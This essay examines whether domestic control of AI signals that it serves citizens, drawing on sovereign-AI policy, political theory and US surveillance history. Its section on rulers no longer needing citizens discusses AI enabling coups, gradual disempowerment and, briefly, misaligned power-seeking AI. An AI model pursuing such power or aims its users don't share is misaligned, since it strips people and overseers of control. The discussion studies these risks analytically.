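# Is domestic control of AI a good sign that it serves citizens?

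## The assumption and what would count as a test of it

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence whose models, data or computing a country tries to keep under national control. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, defined it as a government policy of putting the development, deployment and control of AI "in the hands of domestic actors". Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, treat it as a matter of degree, covering a range of strategies that give a country more capacity to make its own decisions about AI but stop well short of self-sufficiency. Both definitions describe what a country can decide, not how an AI system treats the people who live there, though policy statements often conflate the two.

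The assumption is that AI controlled at home will serve the public better than AI controlled from abroad. A controller is whoever can decide what an AI system does, who may use it and what happens to its data. Control is domestic if the controller is the citizen's own government or a firm based in the citizen's country and subject to its law, and foreign if the controller is another government or a firm subject to another country's law. People who rely on the assumption use the controller's nationality as a proxy for whether the system is aligned with citizens, which is harder to observe. A system is aligned with citizens if it serves the interests and respects the rights of the people subject to it, as distinct from those of its owner or the state.

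### A strong form and a weak form

In its strong form, the assumption is that domestic AI serves citizens and foreign AI does not. Few officials would say this outright, but some come close. In September 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests comparing three models from one Chinese company, DeepSeek, with four American models. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. In the announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His conclusion applied to all foreign AI, including French and Canadian models, which NIST had not tested.

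The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill that members of both US parties introduced in June 2025, would set a narrower restriction. SecurityWeek reported that it would bar federal agencies from using AI that foreign adversaries control. It would not bar an ally's system, so its proxy is hostility between governments rather than foreignness itself.

The weak form of the assumption is that domestic control makes good treatment more likely. The Government of Canada relies on it in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), warning that AI products built and governed elsewhere can shape Canadian lives "without fully reflecting Canadian values, languages, laws, or priorities". The word "can" allows for foreign products that serve Canadians well. The government also worries that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw a platform Canadians depend on, a fear that spread in June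 2026 when the US government blocked access to an Anthropic model. Yet Canada also plans to buy from abroad where that makes sense and welcomes foreign investment in data centres. A government convinced of the strong form could hardly do either. Still, in the launch statement from the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, presented a strategy that creates more of AI's value at home as the way to "protect people" and "reflect our values".

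Vladimir Putin reasons similarly. He told a Moscow conference in November 2025 that language models can influence people's worldviews, so Russia cannot allow "critical dependence on foreign systems", according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. A Canadian and a Russian therefore hear similar arguments for domestic AI, though they have very different means of finding out what their governments do with it. Not every government accepts the proxy. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, argued in June 2026 that countries should choose AI by what it can do, not by where it comes from, according to AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026).

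Much of the case for sovereign AI does not depend on the assumption. Tanner and colleagues reduce the policy case to four goals: keeping critical systems secure and running, capturing economic value while limiting dependence, making AI reflect local language, law and norms, and gaining influence over international rules. Reflecting local language, law and norms directly affects how a system treats people. Security affects it too, since a hospital that loses its software fails its patients. But a country could gain economic value and international influence without changing how its citizens are treated.

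### The layers of control

AI systems are rarely wholly domestic or wholly foreign. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes real AI systems as hybrids and argues that policymakers need a vocabulary for "partial sovereignty". For citizens, six layers matter most: who owns the system, whose courts and police can give its controller orders, who runs it day to day, who made the underlying model, where the data came from, and who supplies the chips.

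Singapore's SEA-LION shows how far these can diverge. The Singaporean government launched this family of language models for Southeast Asia in 2023 with a budget of about $52 million, citing a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities" (quoted in Chavez). AI Singapore, the national AI programme, trained the first version from scratch on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. It built the second on Meta's Llama 3 and the third on Google's Gemma 2. It built one variant of the fourth on Gemma 3 and trained it with Google's cloud infrastructure, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. It built another on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Singapore's National Research Foundation funded a later release, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, which is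 also based on Qwen.

| Layer | Who holds it in SEA-LION | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and funding | AI Singapore, with public money | Singapore |
| Legal jurisdiction | Singapore's courts over the developer; local courts over each operator | Singapore and others |
| Daily operation | Whoever downloads and runs the open model | Varies |
| Base model | Alibaba for the latest Qwen version; earlier Meta and Google | China, United States |
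| Data | The base model's training text, plus AI Singapore's regional text | Mixed |
| Chips and cloud | Nvidia and Amazon for the first version; Google's cloud for a later one | United States |

TechNode reports that Alibaba trained the Qwen base model on 36 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word). The Singaporean version added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, or one for every 360 that Alibaba had already used.

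Whether this should bother a Singaporean depends on the harm, because different harms arise at different layers. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of an open model that runs on a server in Singapore, or read what people type into it, but the model may well keep habits from its original training. A foreign company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can read and store what people type, or cut off their access, wherever the underlying model comes from. A domestically owned model can also reflect another country's perspective because of its training data. Chavez recounts how Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a trial model for traditional Chinese text in 2023. When asked for the date of National Day, it answered 1 October, which is China's. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the tendency of such models to make things up. Chavez thinks training data from China probably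 made the problem worse.

Officials have begun to score the layers separately. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets out a method for grading cloud services, which the Commission then used in a €180 million purchase for EU institutions. The score uses 48 criteria in eight categories, including legal jurisdiction, operations, supply chain, and data and AI, according to the Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). This is far better than a single national label, but most of the categories measure who can control a service. Only "security and compliance" comes close to measuring how the service treats the people whose records it holds.

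Vendors benefit from a loose definition of "sovereign" AI. *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, published in Just Security, notes that researchers have coined the term "sovereignty washing" for global technology firms' rebranding of their ordinary products as sovereign. The article is by writers from Freedom House, an organisation that rates countries on political rights.

### Four things to check

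"Aligned with citizens" is too vague to test, but it can be divided into four testable claims. A system can satisfy some of these claims but not others.

A system may reflect citizens' values, in that its answers and choices resemble what people in the country think. Researchers can test this by putting the same survey questions to a model and to the public and comparing the replies. They have to compare the model with the public rather than with official doctrine, because a government can present censorship as local culture. In 2025, Thailand's state science agency released Pathumma, a model it trained to "understand Thai context and culture". Thai law heavily restricts criticism of the monarchy, and Freedom House predicts that such restrictions will appear in AI systems whose makers yield to government pressure.

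A system may serve citizens' interests, meaning it leaves them better off by measures they would accept, such as a correct diagnosis or a benefit payment that arrives on time. Domestic origin can help or hurt here. Chavez reports that the first SEA-LION identified emotional tone in Southeast Asian languages better than OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading American model, although GPT-4 was much stronger overall. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, worries instead about a gap between citizens and the state, arguing that complete domestic control pulls money and talent towards military uses and away from work on health care and poverty. Frazier reasons from incentives and gives no measurements.

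Another question is whether anyone uses the system to spy on citizens, silence them or wrongly deny them something they are owed. The risk depends largely on the controller's reach, its practical power to arrest a person, tax them, refuse a benefit or cut off a service. Good local fit does not prevent such misuse. Freedom House cites a *New York Times* report on a Beijing conference in November 2025 where companies advertised speech recognition aimed at China's ethnic minorities. Software that understands a minority language well could help its speakers see a doctor, but it could also help the police listen to them.

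The last question is whether citizens can correct a system that has harmed them. This depends on accountability, meaning the ways they can expose, punish or reverse what a controller does, including through elections, courts, the press and regulators. Evidence of accountability would be the share of appeals that succeed, how long they take, and whether a court has ever stopped a system. Freedom House accepts that state-backed AI may carry censorship in democracies too, but considers the danger much greater where civil society can barely hold the government to account.

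### Testing a proxy

A proxy is useful if knowing it changes what a person should expect. To test whether a controller's nationality is a useful proxy, we can compare the share of domestic systems that harm people with the share of foreign systems that do. The numbers below are invented.

| Controller | Harmed people | Did not harm people | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 250 | 4,750 | 5% |
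| Foreign | 50 | 450 | 10% |

In this country, a foreign system is twice as likely to do harm as a domestic one. A newspaper reader might conclude that foreign control is safer, because domestic scandals would outnumber foreign ones five to one. Even so, the strong form of the assumption fails badly, since 250 domestic systems hurt people and 450 foreign ones did not. The weak form holds, but it is less useful to a citizen than it seems. About 5.5 per cent of all 5,500 systems do harm, so learning that a system is domestic lowers the estimated risk by only half a percentage point. Learning that it is foreign raises the estimate to 10 per cent, which is worth knowing, though nine in ten foreign systems are harmless.

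The difference in harm may also be due to a feature other than nationality. Suppose that 3,500 of the domestic systems and 100 of the foreign ones let people appeal to an independent body. Among these, 70 domestic and 2 foreign systems did harm, which is 2 per cent in each case. Among the systems without an appeal, 180 of 1,500 domestic ones and 48 of 400 foreign ones did harm, which is 12 per cent in each case. The totals match the table, but once we know whether a system offers an appeal, its nationality doesn't help us predict harm. Domestic systems did less harm overall only because a larger share of them offered appeals. A government that replaced foreign systems with domestic ones without adding appeals would not reduce the harm. A defender of domestic control could fairly reply that home courts make appeals possible, in which case nationality does matter, through its effect on appeals.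 Evidence for the assumption has to distinguish between these two explanations.

A fair test must also compare similar systems, such as chatbots with chatbots, and weigh each harm by its severity. A chatbot with odd opinions and a program that stops disability payments should not count as equal harms.

### Exposure and disclosure

Two distortions affect nearly all the real evidence. The first is that citizens are exposed to far more domestic systems with power over them than foreign ones. The tax office, the police, the benefits agency and the public school are domestic, and each may use AI to make decisions about a person. Foreign governments make almost no such decisions about people outside their borders. Domestic failures would therefore outnumber foreign ones even if foreign controllers behaved worse. For some kinds of decision, the foreign row of the table is almost empty, so no one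 can calculate a rate from it.

Commercial AI often reverses the pattern. CSET estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing and China has 15 per cent, so people elsewhere mostly depend on foreign suppliers. The Canadian government describes the country's AI data centres and cloud services as largely foreign-owned. A raw count of chatbot failures in Canada would make foreign firms look bad because they supply most of the chatbots, just as a raw count of wrongly stopped benefits makes the state look bad because it runs the benefits system.

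The other distortion comes from unequal disclosure. Open societies publish many of their abuses through courts, inquiries and newspapers, while closed ones hide theirs. Suppose controllers in an open country commit 100 abuses and half come to light, while controllers in a closed country commit 400 and one in twenty does. The public record then holds 50 cases from the open country and 20 from the closed one, although the closed country has four times as many abuses. Counting the systems correctly does not fix this, because the number of harms is itself wrong. Compared with control from the other country, domestic control therefore looks worse than it is to people in the open country and better than it is to people in the closed one.

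A published scandal is therefore mixed evidence. It shows that a controller used its power against citizens, but also that someone could discover and report the abuse, which is part of correcting it. Governments also look hardest for faults in their rivals' AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. Even if those tests are sound, the number of known faults in any country's AI depends partly on who looked for them.

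Some kinds of evidence are less affected. Researchers can question a model directly without the controller's cooperation. They can also compare domestic and foreign firms inside one open country, where both face the same press and courts, or follow a single system as it moves from a foreign controller to a domestic one. The evidence is still uneven, because a foreign controller may keep its records where no local court can order it to produce them.

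## Theoretical arguments for and against trusting domestic control

The main theoretical argument for domestic control is about who can hold a controller to account, which is harder when the controller is foreign and its records are difficult to get. Economists and political scientists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about the work and has its own interests. For example, a shop owner (the principal) can't watch a manager (the agent) all day but can check the books, withhold a bonus or hire someone else, so the manager has a reason to behave even when nobody is looking.

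### Citizens as principals

In a democracy, the government is the citizens' agent. Whoever controls an AI system can often gain by treating people badly, for instance by selling their data or refusing them benefits to save money, but will hold back if they expect to lose more than they gain. Citizens can impose heavy losses on a domestic controller by voting out the ministers responsible, suing, pressing for a public inquiry or going on strike. They can do little of this to a controller abroad, so the domestic one has more reason to treat them well.

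Suppose, for example, that two equally greedy companies, one domestic and one foreign, could each make $10 million by selling patients' records, and that the fine for doing so is $100 million. If the domestic company has a one in four chance of being fined, its expected fine is $25 million, so it should expect to lose money on the sale. If the foreign company's chance of being fined is only one in twenty, its expected fine is $5 million, so it should expect to profit.

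Foreign governments may also have worse motives. A foreign government owes nothing to people who can't vote for it and may gain at their expense, for instance by stealing trade secrets or threatening to cut off a service during a dispute. A home government usually loses tax revenue when its citizens become poorer.

The argument has a few weaknesses. Voters choose a parliament, which supports ministers, who direct an agency, which hires a contractor, who writes the software. A person harmed by the software is many steps removed from the people who wrote it, and has one vote every few years to express a view on that and every other issue. Governments may also respond to some principals more than others, which researchers have studied by comparing policy with the wishes of rich and average voters. Some people who live under a domestic system aren't principals at all. A migrant worker, for example,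 is subject to the same police software as a citizen but usually can't vote in national elections.

A company's nationality matters mainly because it affects what a court can seize. Citizens do not elect a domestic firm's board, so its customers rely on courts and regulators, which can also fine a foreign firm if it has staff, bank accounts or valuable customers in the country. A foreign firm with a large local office may therefore be easier to hold to account than a domestic start-up with no money.

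### What one's own state can do to a person

One argument against trusting domestic control is that a government usually has more power over its own citizens than a foreign government or company does. It can arrest them or stop their pensions, which a foreign government usually can't, and it can combine tax, health and police records that a foreign company would hold only in part, if at all.

The home government also has the strongest motive to watch its critics, because they can remove it from office. A campaigner against police violence in Chicago matters a great deal to the Chicago police and hardly at all to officials in Beijing. The best-known example in a democracy is the FBI's COINTELPRO programme, which secretly targeted American political groups. For most people, only their own government has a reason to silence them, though governments also pursue exiles, and foreign spies take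 a close interest in diplomats and engineers.

Domestic control can also weaken accountability, because the government that citizens need to restrain commands the police, writes the secrecy laws and often helps choose the judges. A foreign controller can lobby or bribe, but it normally can't rewrite the law under which its victims sue.

A state's reach over its citizens has benefits too. The state that can stop a pension also pays it, and a government with no power over its citizens couldn't protect them from a foreign company or from each other.

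### A model of motive, reach and restraint

A simple model can combine the two cases:

harm = motive × reach × chance of no restraint

Motive runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the controller would gain from harming a person. Reach runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much damage the controller could do. The last term is the probability that no court, voter, regulator or official stops it in time. The numbers below are invented.

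| Country and controller | Motive | Reach | Chance of no restraint | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, domestic | 0.2 | 100 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Democracy, foreign | 0.4 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Autocracy, domestic | 0.4 | 100 | 0.8 | 32 |
| Autocracy, foreign | 0.4 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |

Domestic control is half as harmful as foreign control in the democracy, even though the domestic controller has ten times the reach, but it is sixteen times as harmful in the autocracy. The foreign controller is the same in both countries, so the reversal is due entirely to domestic differences.

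The result for the democracy depends heavily on restraint. With the other numbers fixed, domestic harm is 20 times the chance of no restraint, so it exceeds the foreign harm of 2 when that chance is above 10 per cent. Courts and voters in this democracy fail 5 per cent of the time. If they failed 12.5 per cent of the time, its citizens would be safer with the foreign controller. In the autocracy, domestic control would become the safer choice only if the chance of no restraint fell from 80 per cent to below 5 per cent.

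Two people in the same country can also be right to rank domestic and foreign control differently. For a journalist in the democracy who is investigating the security services, the government's motive to harm her might be 0.8 rather than 0.2. Her expected harm from domestic control would then be 4, twice the foreign figure. For a patient whose hospital runs on software that a foreign firm can switch off, the firm's reach might be 40 rather than 10. Expected harm from foreign control would then be 8, giving the patient a good reason to want a domestic supplier.

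An obvious weakness of the model is that its three terms affect each other. A government that rarely meets resistance can extend its reach and act on motives it would otherwise drop. An autocrat can also order foreign firms to hand over users' data as a condition of doing business, and then the foreign row starts to resemble the domestic one. The model also counts only harm, so it can't show whether a controller does enough good to make up for it.

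### Rulers who need few supporters

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, offer selectorate theory as an explanation of why an autocrat would have a stronger motive to mistreat people than an elected leader. They assume that all leaders want to stay in office, and they ask whose support a leader needs to do so.

The selectorate is everyone who could become one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in power. In most democracies, the selectorate is the whole electorate, and the winning coalition is a group of voters large enough to win an election. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also gave every adult a vote, but Hussein depended on the Republican Guard and a small group of kinsmen.

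Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and exemption from the law, which only those supporters enjoy, or with public goods, such as clean water and fair courts, which benefit everyone. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend, and that spending it on clean water would be worth $500 to each resident. A leader who needs 100 supporters can give each of them $10 million, and would do better to pay them than to spend the money on water. A leader who needs five million supporters could give each of them only $200, so water is the better way to keep their votes. With these invented figures, water becomes the better choice once a leader needs more than two million supporters, whether or not the leader is kind.

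The problem is worse when the selectorate is large and the coalition is small. A supporter who deserts the ruler to help a rival into power risks being left out, because the rival can pick new supporters from a huge pool. Supporters therefore stay loyal to a ruler who governs badly, as long as the bribes continue. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put the chance of being left out at only about half in a democracy, where the private benefits at stake are also small.

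Their data broadly fit the theory. Since 1952, real income per person grew by an average of 3.04 per cent a year under the 176 most democratic leaders and 1.78 per cent under the 179 most autocratic. They also compared leaders whose countries had large black markets in currency, a sign of favours to insiders, with leaders who delivered peace and fast growth. Among leaders with small coalitions, a tenth of the black-market group could expect to stay in power for at least 19 years, compared with 13.5 years for the peace-and-growth group. Among leaders with large coalitions, the peace-and-growth group lasted longer, with a tenth expected to stay at least 12.5 years, compared with 8 years for the black-market group.

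These comparisons can't prove that coalition size causes good government, since rich and peaceful countries may find it easier to have large coalitions. The researchers call their measures "crude and primitive". They score a country from 0 to 1 on features such as whether soldiers run it and whether rivals compete for office, rather than counting supporters. After critics faulted the statistics in a later book on the theory, the team accepted a complaint about control variables but maintained that coalition size predicts who gets what.

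The theory helps explain how a leader can depend on only a few supporters even in a democracy. Where local bosses can deliver whole blocs of votes, a leader need only satisfy the bosses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore give India a lower score for coalition size than for democracy, and they make the same point about Chicago under Mayor Daley. A citizen of such a place has a domestic government and a vote, but the government may not need that citizen's support.

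They also compare how Leopold II ruled at home and abroad. He was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium, he depended on an elected government and supported public works, laws to protect women and children, and votes for all men. In the Congo, he depended on a private army, which forced people to collect ivory and rubber and beat, maimed or killed those who missed their quotas. As many as 10 million people may have died.

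Leopold ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so his character can't explain the difference. But the two also differed in ways unrelated to coalitions, including the racism with which Europeans justified colonial rule. The case supports the weak form of the assumption, because the Belgians had power over Leopold that the Congolese lacked. It doesn't show that people are safe when their own ruler depends on a private army. Hussein's subjects were his compatriots, but most of them were as dispensable to him as the Congolese were to Leopold.

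### When foreign rulers govern well

If a ruler's incentives matter more than where the ruler comes from, foreigners should sometimes govern well. In *Alien Rule*, Hechter (2013) argues that they do, and that people can come to accept as legitimate foreign rulers who follow fair procedures, grow the economy and provide plenty of public services that suit the local culture.

In medieval Genoa, one of Hechter's cases, two powerful clans and their allies had fought on and off for thirty years. In 1194 the city accepted a podestà, an outsider who served as its military leader, judge and administrator, usually for a year. An agent of the German emperor proposed the first podestà. When that podestà died in office, the Genoese chose his successor without asking the emperor and went on hiring outsiders for most of the next 150 years.

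The podestà's main qualification was being foreign, since neither clan would trust a member of the other. The Genoese paid him well and let him bring his own soldiers, enough to sway a fight between the clans but too few to seize the city. Neither he nor his close relatives could marry, trade or buy property there. At the end of his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and pay any fines before he left. In a later article, *Internal Colonialism, Alien Rule, and Famine in Ireland and Ukraine*, Hechter (2021) credits the system with settling the clans' conflict and raising growth substantially for more than a century.

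The main objection, which Hechter accepts, is that foreign rulers are usually indifferent to the people they rule and more often exploit them than help them, because states seize territory for their own purposes. During the Irish famine of 1845–50 and the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33, governments in London and Moscow kept exporting food from places where people were starving. Hechter says only that Irish and Ukrainian leaders might have done more, since native rulers generally have stronger incentives to respond. But after independence, Ireland's own governments held back its economy for decades by restricting trade and foreign investment.

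Hechter explains the exceptions by incentives. Foreign rulers govern well when doing so benefits them, for example because a prosperous territory makes them richer or because the territory could credibly threaten to secede. That threat can win concessions, but it is risky. Stalin's fear that Ukraine might secede may have made Soviet policy there harsher.

Genoa is also an odd example of foreign rule, because the podestà was under local control. The Genoese hired him, audited him and sent him home. Another of Hechter's cases, the Chinese Maritime Customs Service, which collected duties and maintained lighthouses, was also partly under local control. According to the historian Richard Horowitz, foreigners led the service for almost a century, but it belonged to the Chinese government. Even hostile Chinese historians praise its lack of corruption, according to Columbia University Press's *Hans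 van de Ven on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*. These cases are better evidence for hiring foreigners on strict terms than for submitting to them. A government that buys a foreign AI system on a fixed-term contract, with an outside audit and a right to leave, is doing roughly what Genoa did.

A laboratory experiment suggests that citizens may distrust a foreign controller of AI even if it has done nothing wrong, and may excuse misconduct by a domestic one. In *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers*, Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues (2016) separated a ruler's foreignness from other characteristics in a study of American and Israeli students. The students complied less with foreign rulers than with native ones, and giving rulers the power to punish didn't close the gap. The experiment did not test how foreign rulers treat people.

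### If rulers stop needing citizens

So far the case for domestic control has assumed that governments need their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that advanced AI could end that need. They think states serve people largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service, and that this everyday dependence may matter even more than elections in keeping governments in line.

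AI could make the state less dependent on its citizens. If AI systems did most of the work, the state would collect most of its revenue from the companies that own them and have less reason to pay for schools or keep workers healthy. If software and drones replaced police and soldiers, a government would no longer need people who might refuse to fire on a crowd. With better surveillance, it could stop protests before they grew. AI could also draft laws and decide cases, making the legal system harder for ordinary people to understand or use. A government that disliked these changes might still go along with them for fear of falling behind rival states.

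Some writers call the economic part of this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. In related work, *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith study how leaders respond to a possible revolution. Leaders can provide more public goods to calm people down, or restrict freedom of assembly and information so that people can't organise. Their choice depends partly on where the government gets its money.

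The same reasoning applies to coups. Someone who seizes power has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed one person, the winning coalition could shrink to that person and a few technicians. This could happen in a democracy, and the person who seized power would probably be a fellow citizen.

Judging by oil states, government revenue that doesn't come from citizens seems to make neglect possible but not certain, and institutions that exist beforehand make a large difference. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 under a sultan who didn't need his subjects' taxes, although *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the oil states where most people live in abject poverty. In Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income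 per person, the rate fell only from 263 to 109. Norway has done better than either, but it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil.

Citizens also keep their votes when they stop working. Pensioners pay relatively little tax and can't easily strike, yet politicians in most democracies court them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would lean on AI for advice and citizens would struggle to understand or challenge the results. That is possible, but their argument here is mostly a chain of plausible incentives, with oil states as the main evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, which seems fair.

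*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another critique, accepts that people could lose power without any AI system deliberately seizing it. But it argues that these scenarios still depend on AI being misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its users don't share, and rates them as much less worrying than AI that seeks power. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, examines whether human-level AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, but calls this a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome with very bad effects.

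If the danger is real, the time to act is while governments still need voters. *Position* proposes passing a tax on the use of AI in advance for this reason. But the tax would give the state another source of income that doesn't depend on workers, so it would help only if the law also made the money hard to withhold from citizens.

Advanced AI could make domestic control a less reliable proxy because domestic controllers have more restraint to lose. Suppose it raised the chance of no restraint in the example democracy from 5 to 20 per cent for the domestic controller, and from 50 to 100 per cent for the foreign one. Expected harm would then be 4 from each, so a citizen could no longer tell which was safer from where it was based. The harms would be equal, even though the domestic controller is more likely to be restrained, because its reach is much greater.

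### American or Chinese control of advanced AI

Most people are citizens of neither the United States nor China, the two countries that lead in AI. On the forum LessWrong, Tomás B. (2025) asked, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* The title refers to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), the US government (USG), and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The replies were divided, and several came from people outside both countries.

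Erich Grunewald gave the main argument for American control. American voters, courts, journalists and non-profits can obstruct a reckless project or an attempt to seize power, and the Chinese system has far fewer such obstacles. The world would also be more likely to hear about accidents and near misses in the United States, because the Chinese government censors the press. Another commenter answered that leading AI laboratories publish little wherever they are. That is a reasonable point about companies, but a secretive company in an open country still has to worry about leaks and lawsuits.

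Jackson Wagner added that China had a much smaller community of researchers working on the dangers of very advanced AI. Mitchell Porter qualified this by citing a 2024 report by Concordia AI, which counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems. The count shows that the field existed, but not whether any company or official took the researchers' advice.

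On the other side, one commenter expected the Chinese government to share the wealth from AI more equally, since American growth has gone disproportionately to the rich. Wagner granted that Xi Jinping, China's leader, seems to care about reducing poverty, but pointed to the repression in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong. Those cases count heavily against the idea that a government which shares wealth will also respect rights. All three places are under Beijing's control, so they also count against treating domestic control as a sign that AI serves citizens. Taiwan counts against it too, because it shares much of China's cultural heritage but has competitive elections. The concern about Chinese control is therefore really about one system of government.

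A commenter called sanyer made a more serious argument against trusting American control, doubting that any democracy could survive superhuman AI. Whichever group controlled it would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, including the courts and voters meant to restrain that group. If so, the checks that Grunewald relies on would fail when they were most needed. The argument depends on one group getting far ahead and staying there. If several companies and agencies had comparable systems, they could restrain one another, and existing institutions would have more time to respond.

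People who are citizens of neither country have a further reason for doubt, because American checks and balances make the government accountable to Americans. A commenter called Afterimage, who is not American, thought that Americans would clearly be better off if the United States won but couldn't see why its government would care about anyone else. Afterimage's best argument for the American side was that its president would be gone within four years. The limits that companies set can also leave out foreigners. Anthropic has said it won't allow its AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance, but that limit, as worded, doesn't cover surveillance of people in other countries.

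An open society can still protect foreigners indirectly. Its journalists and courts may expose what it does abroad, and its voters may object. Leopold gave up the Congo in 1908 after outsiders exposed the slave labour there, but he had held it for more than twenty years. This possibility of correction gives a Kenyan, for example, some reason to prefer American control, provided American institutions hold, but it doesn't give them a vote or much of a claim in court. How the controlling country treated Kenyans would depend a good deal on whether it profited from treating them well and whether Kenya could take its business elsewhere, much as Hechter found with foreign rulers.

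## Historical records of governments spying on their own citizens

The case for domestic control depends on how often courts, voters and officials actually restrain the state, which theory can't settle. Most AI systems are too new to have much of a history, but governments have used other surveillance tools on their own citizens for decades. In the United States, official investigators have examined the files and documented three cases particularly well: an FBI campaign against political groups, a secret wiretapping programme that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a law aimed at foreigners under which the government also collects Americans' messages.

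### COINTELPRO

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was a series of FBI campaigns that ran from 1956 to 1971. The fullest account comes from a Senate committee led by Frank Church, which questioned FBI staff and read the Bureau's files in 1975. The Church Committee's staff report, *COINTELPRO* (1976), lists five targets: the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, black nationalists, and the student New Left. The FBI used these labels loosely. It never defined the New Left, and its "black nationalist" targets included Martin Luther King Jr.'s Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which preached nonviolence.

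The FBI wanted to disrupt these groups as well as watch them. Headquarters approved 2,370 of the 3,247 actions that field offices proposed, or 73 per cent. More than half of the approved actions were against the Communist Party. Some were petty, such as sending magazine articles to college administrators, and others were cruel. In St Louis, agents wrote to the husband of a white woman who worked with black activists, accusing her of affairs and signing the letter "A Soul Sister". They later reported to headquarters that the couple had separated.

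A few of the FBI's actions could have got people killed. In 1969 its Chicago office sent an anonymous letter to the leader of a street gang, claiming that the Black Panthers planned to murder him, hoping he would retaliate. Agents elsewhere spread false rumours that some activists were police informers, which was dangerous for anyone in a violent group.

The Church Committee traced COINTELPRO partly to the FBI's frustration with Supreme Court rulings that had made it harder to prosecute dissidents openly. The FBI responded by working in secret, where judges couldn't see what it was doing.

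The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. ran alongside COINTELPRO and used many of the same methods. The FBI suspected some of King's advisers of Communist ties, and in October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy let it tap his phones. Agents also hid microphones in his hotel rooms. In November 1964, weeks before King received the Nobel Peace Prize, the FBI mailed him a tape of hotel recordings with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. It also offered material about his private life to journalists, who didn't print it or tell their readers what the FBI was doing. Nicholas Katzenbach, who succeeded Kennedy as attorney general, testified that he had warned President Johnson about the approaches to journalists. The FBI was still trying to damage King's reputation after his murder in 1968.

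Burglars exposed the FBI programmes known as COINTELPRO. On 8 March 1971 eight people who called themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of its files to newspapers and members of Congress. One page carried the then unfamiliar word "COINTELPRO". The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, closed the programmes seven weeks later. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued the government to find out what the word meant and obtained the first explanatory documents in December 1973.

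*Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the main volume on domestic abuses by the Senate's Church Committee, reports that the CIA and the FBI ran twelve illegal mail-opening programmes between 1940 and 1973. At one hearing, the committee also heard that FBI reports gave the Army and the CIA much of the raw material for their own domestic spying.

The United States later tightened its rules on domestic surveillance. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi restricted FBI investigations of political groups, and the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes.

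Individual remedies were much weaker. No official went to prison for COINTELPRO. In 1980 a jury convicted two senior FBI men of approving illegal break-ins during a separate hunt for violent radicals, but President Reagan pardoned both the next year. The Socialist Workers Party sued in 1973 and won $264,000 in 1986. The largest payment followed a 1969 raid in which Chicago police killed Fred Hampton, a Black Panther leader, after an FBI informant supplied a floor plan of his flat. The survivors and the families of the dead eventually settled with the federal, county and city governments for $1.85 million.

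### Stellar Wind

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to bypass the 1978 law. Under the programme, code-named Stellar Wind, the NSA listened to phone calls and read emails if one end was abroad and it suspected a link to terrorism. It also collected records of phone calls and internet messages in bulk. These records showed who contacted whom and when, but not the content, and they covered huge numbers of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

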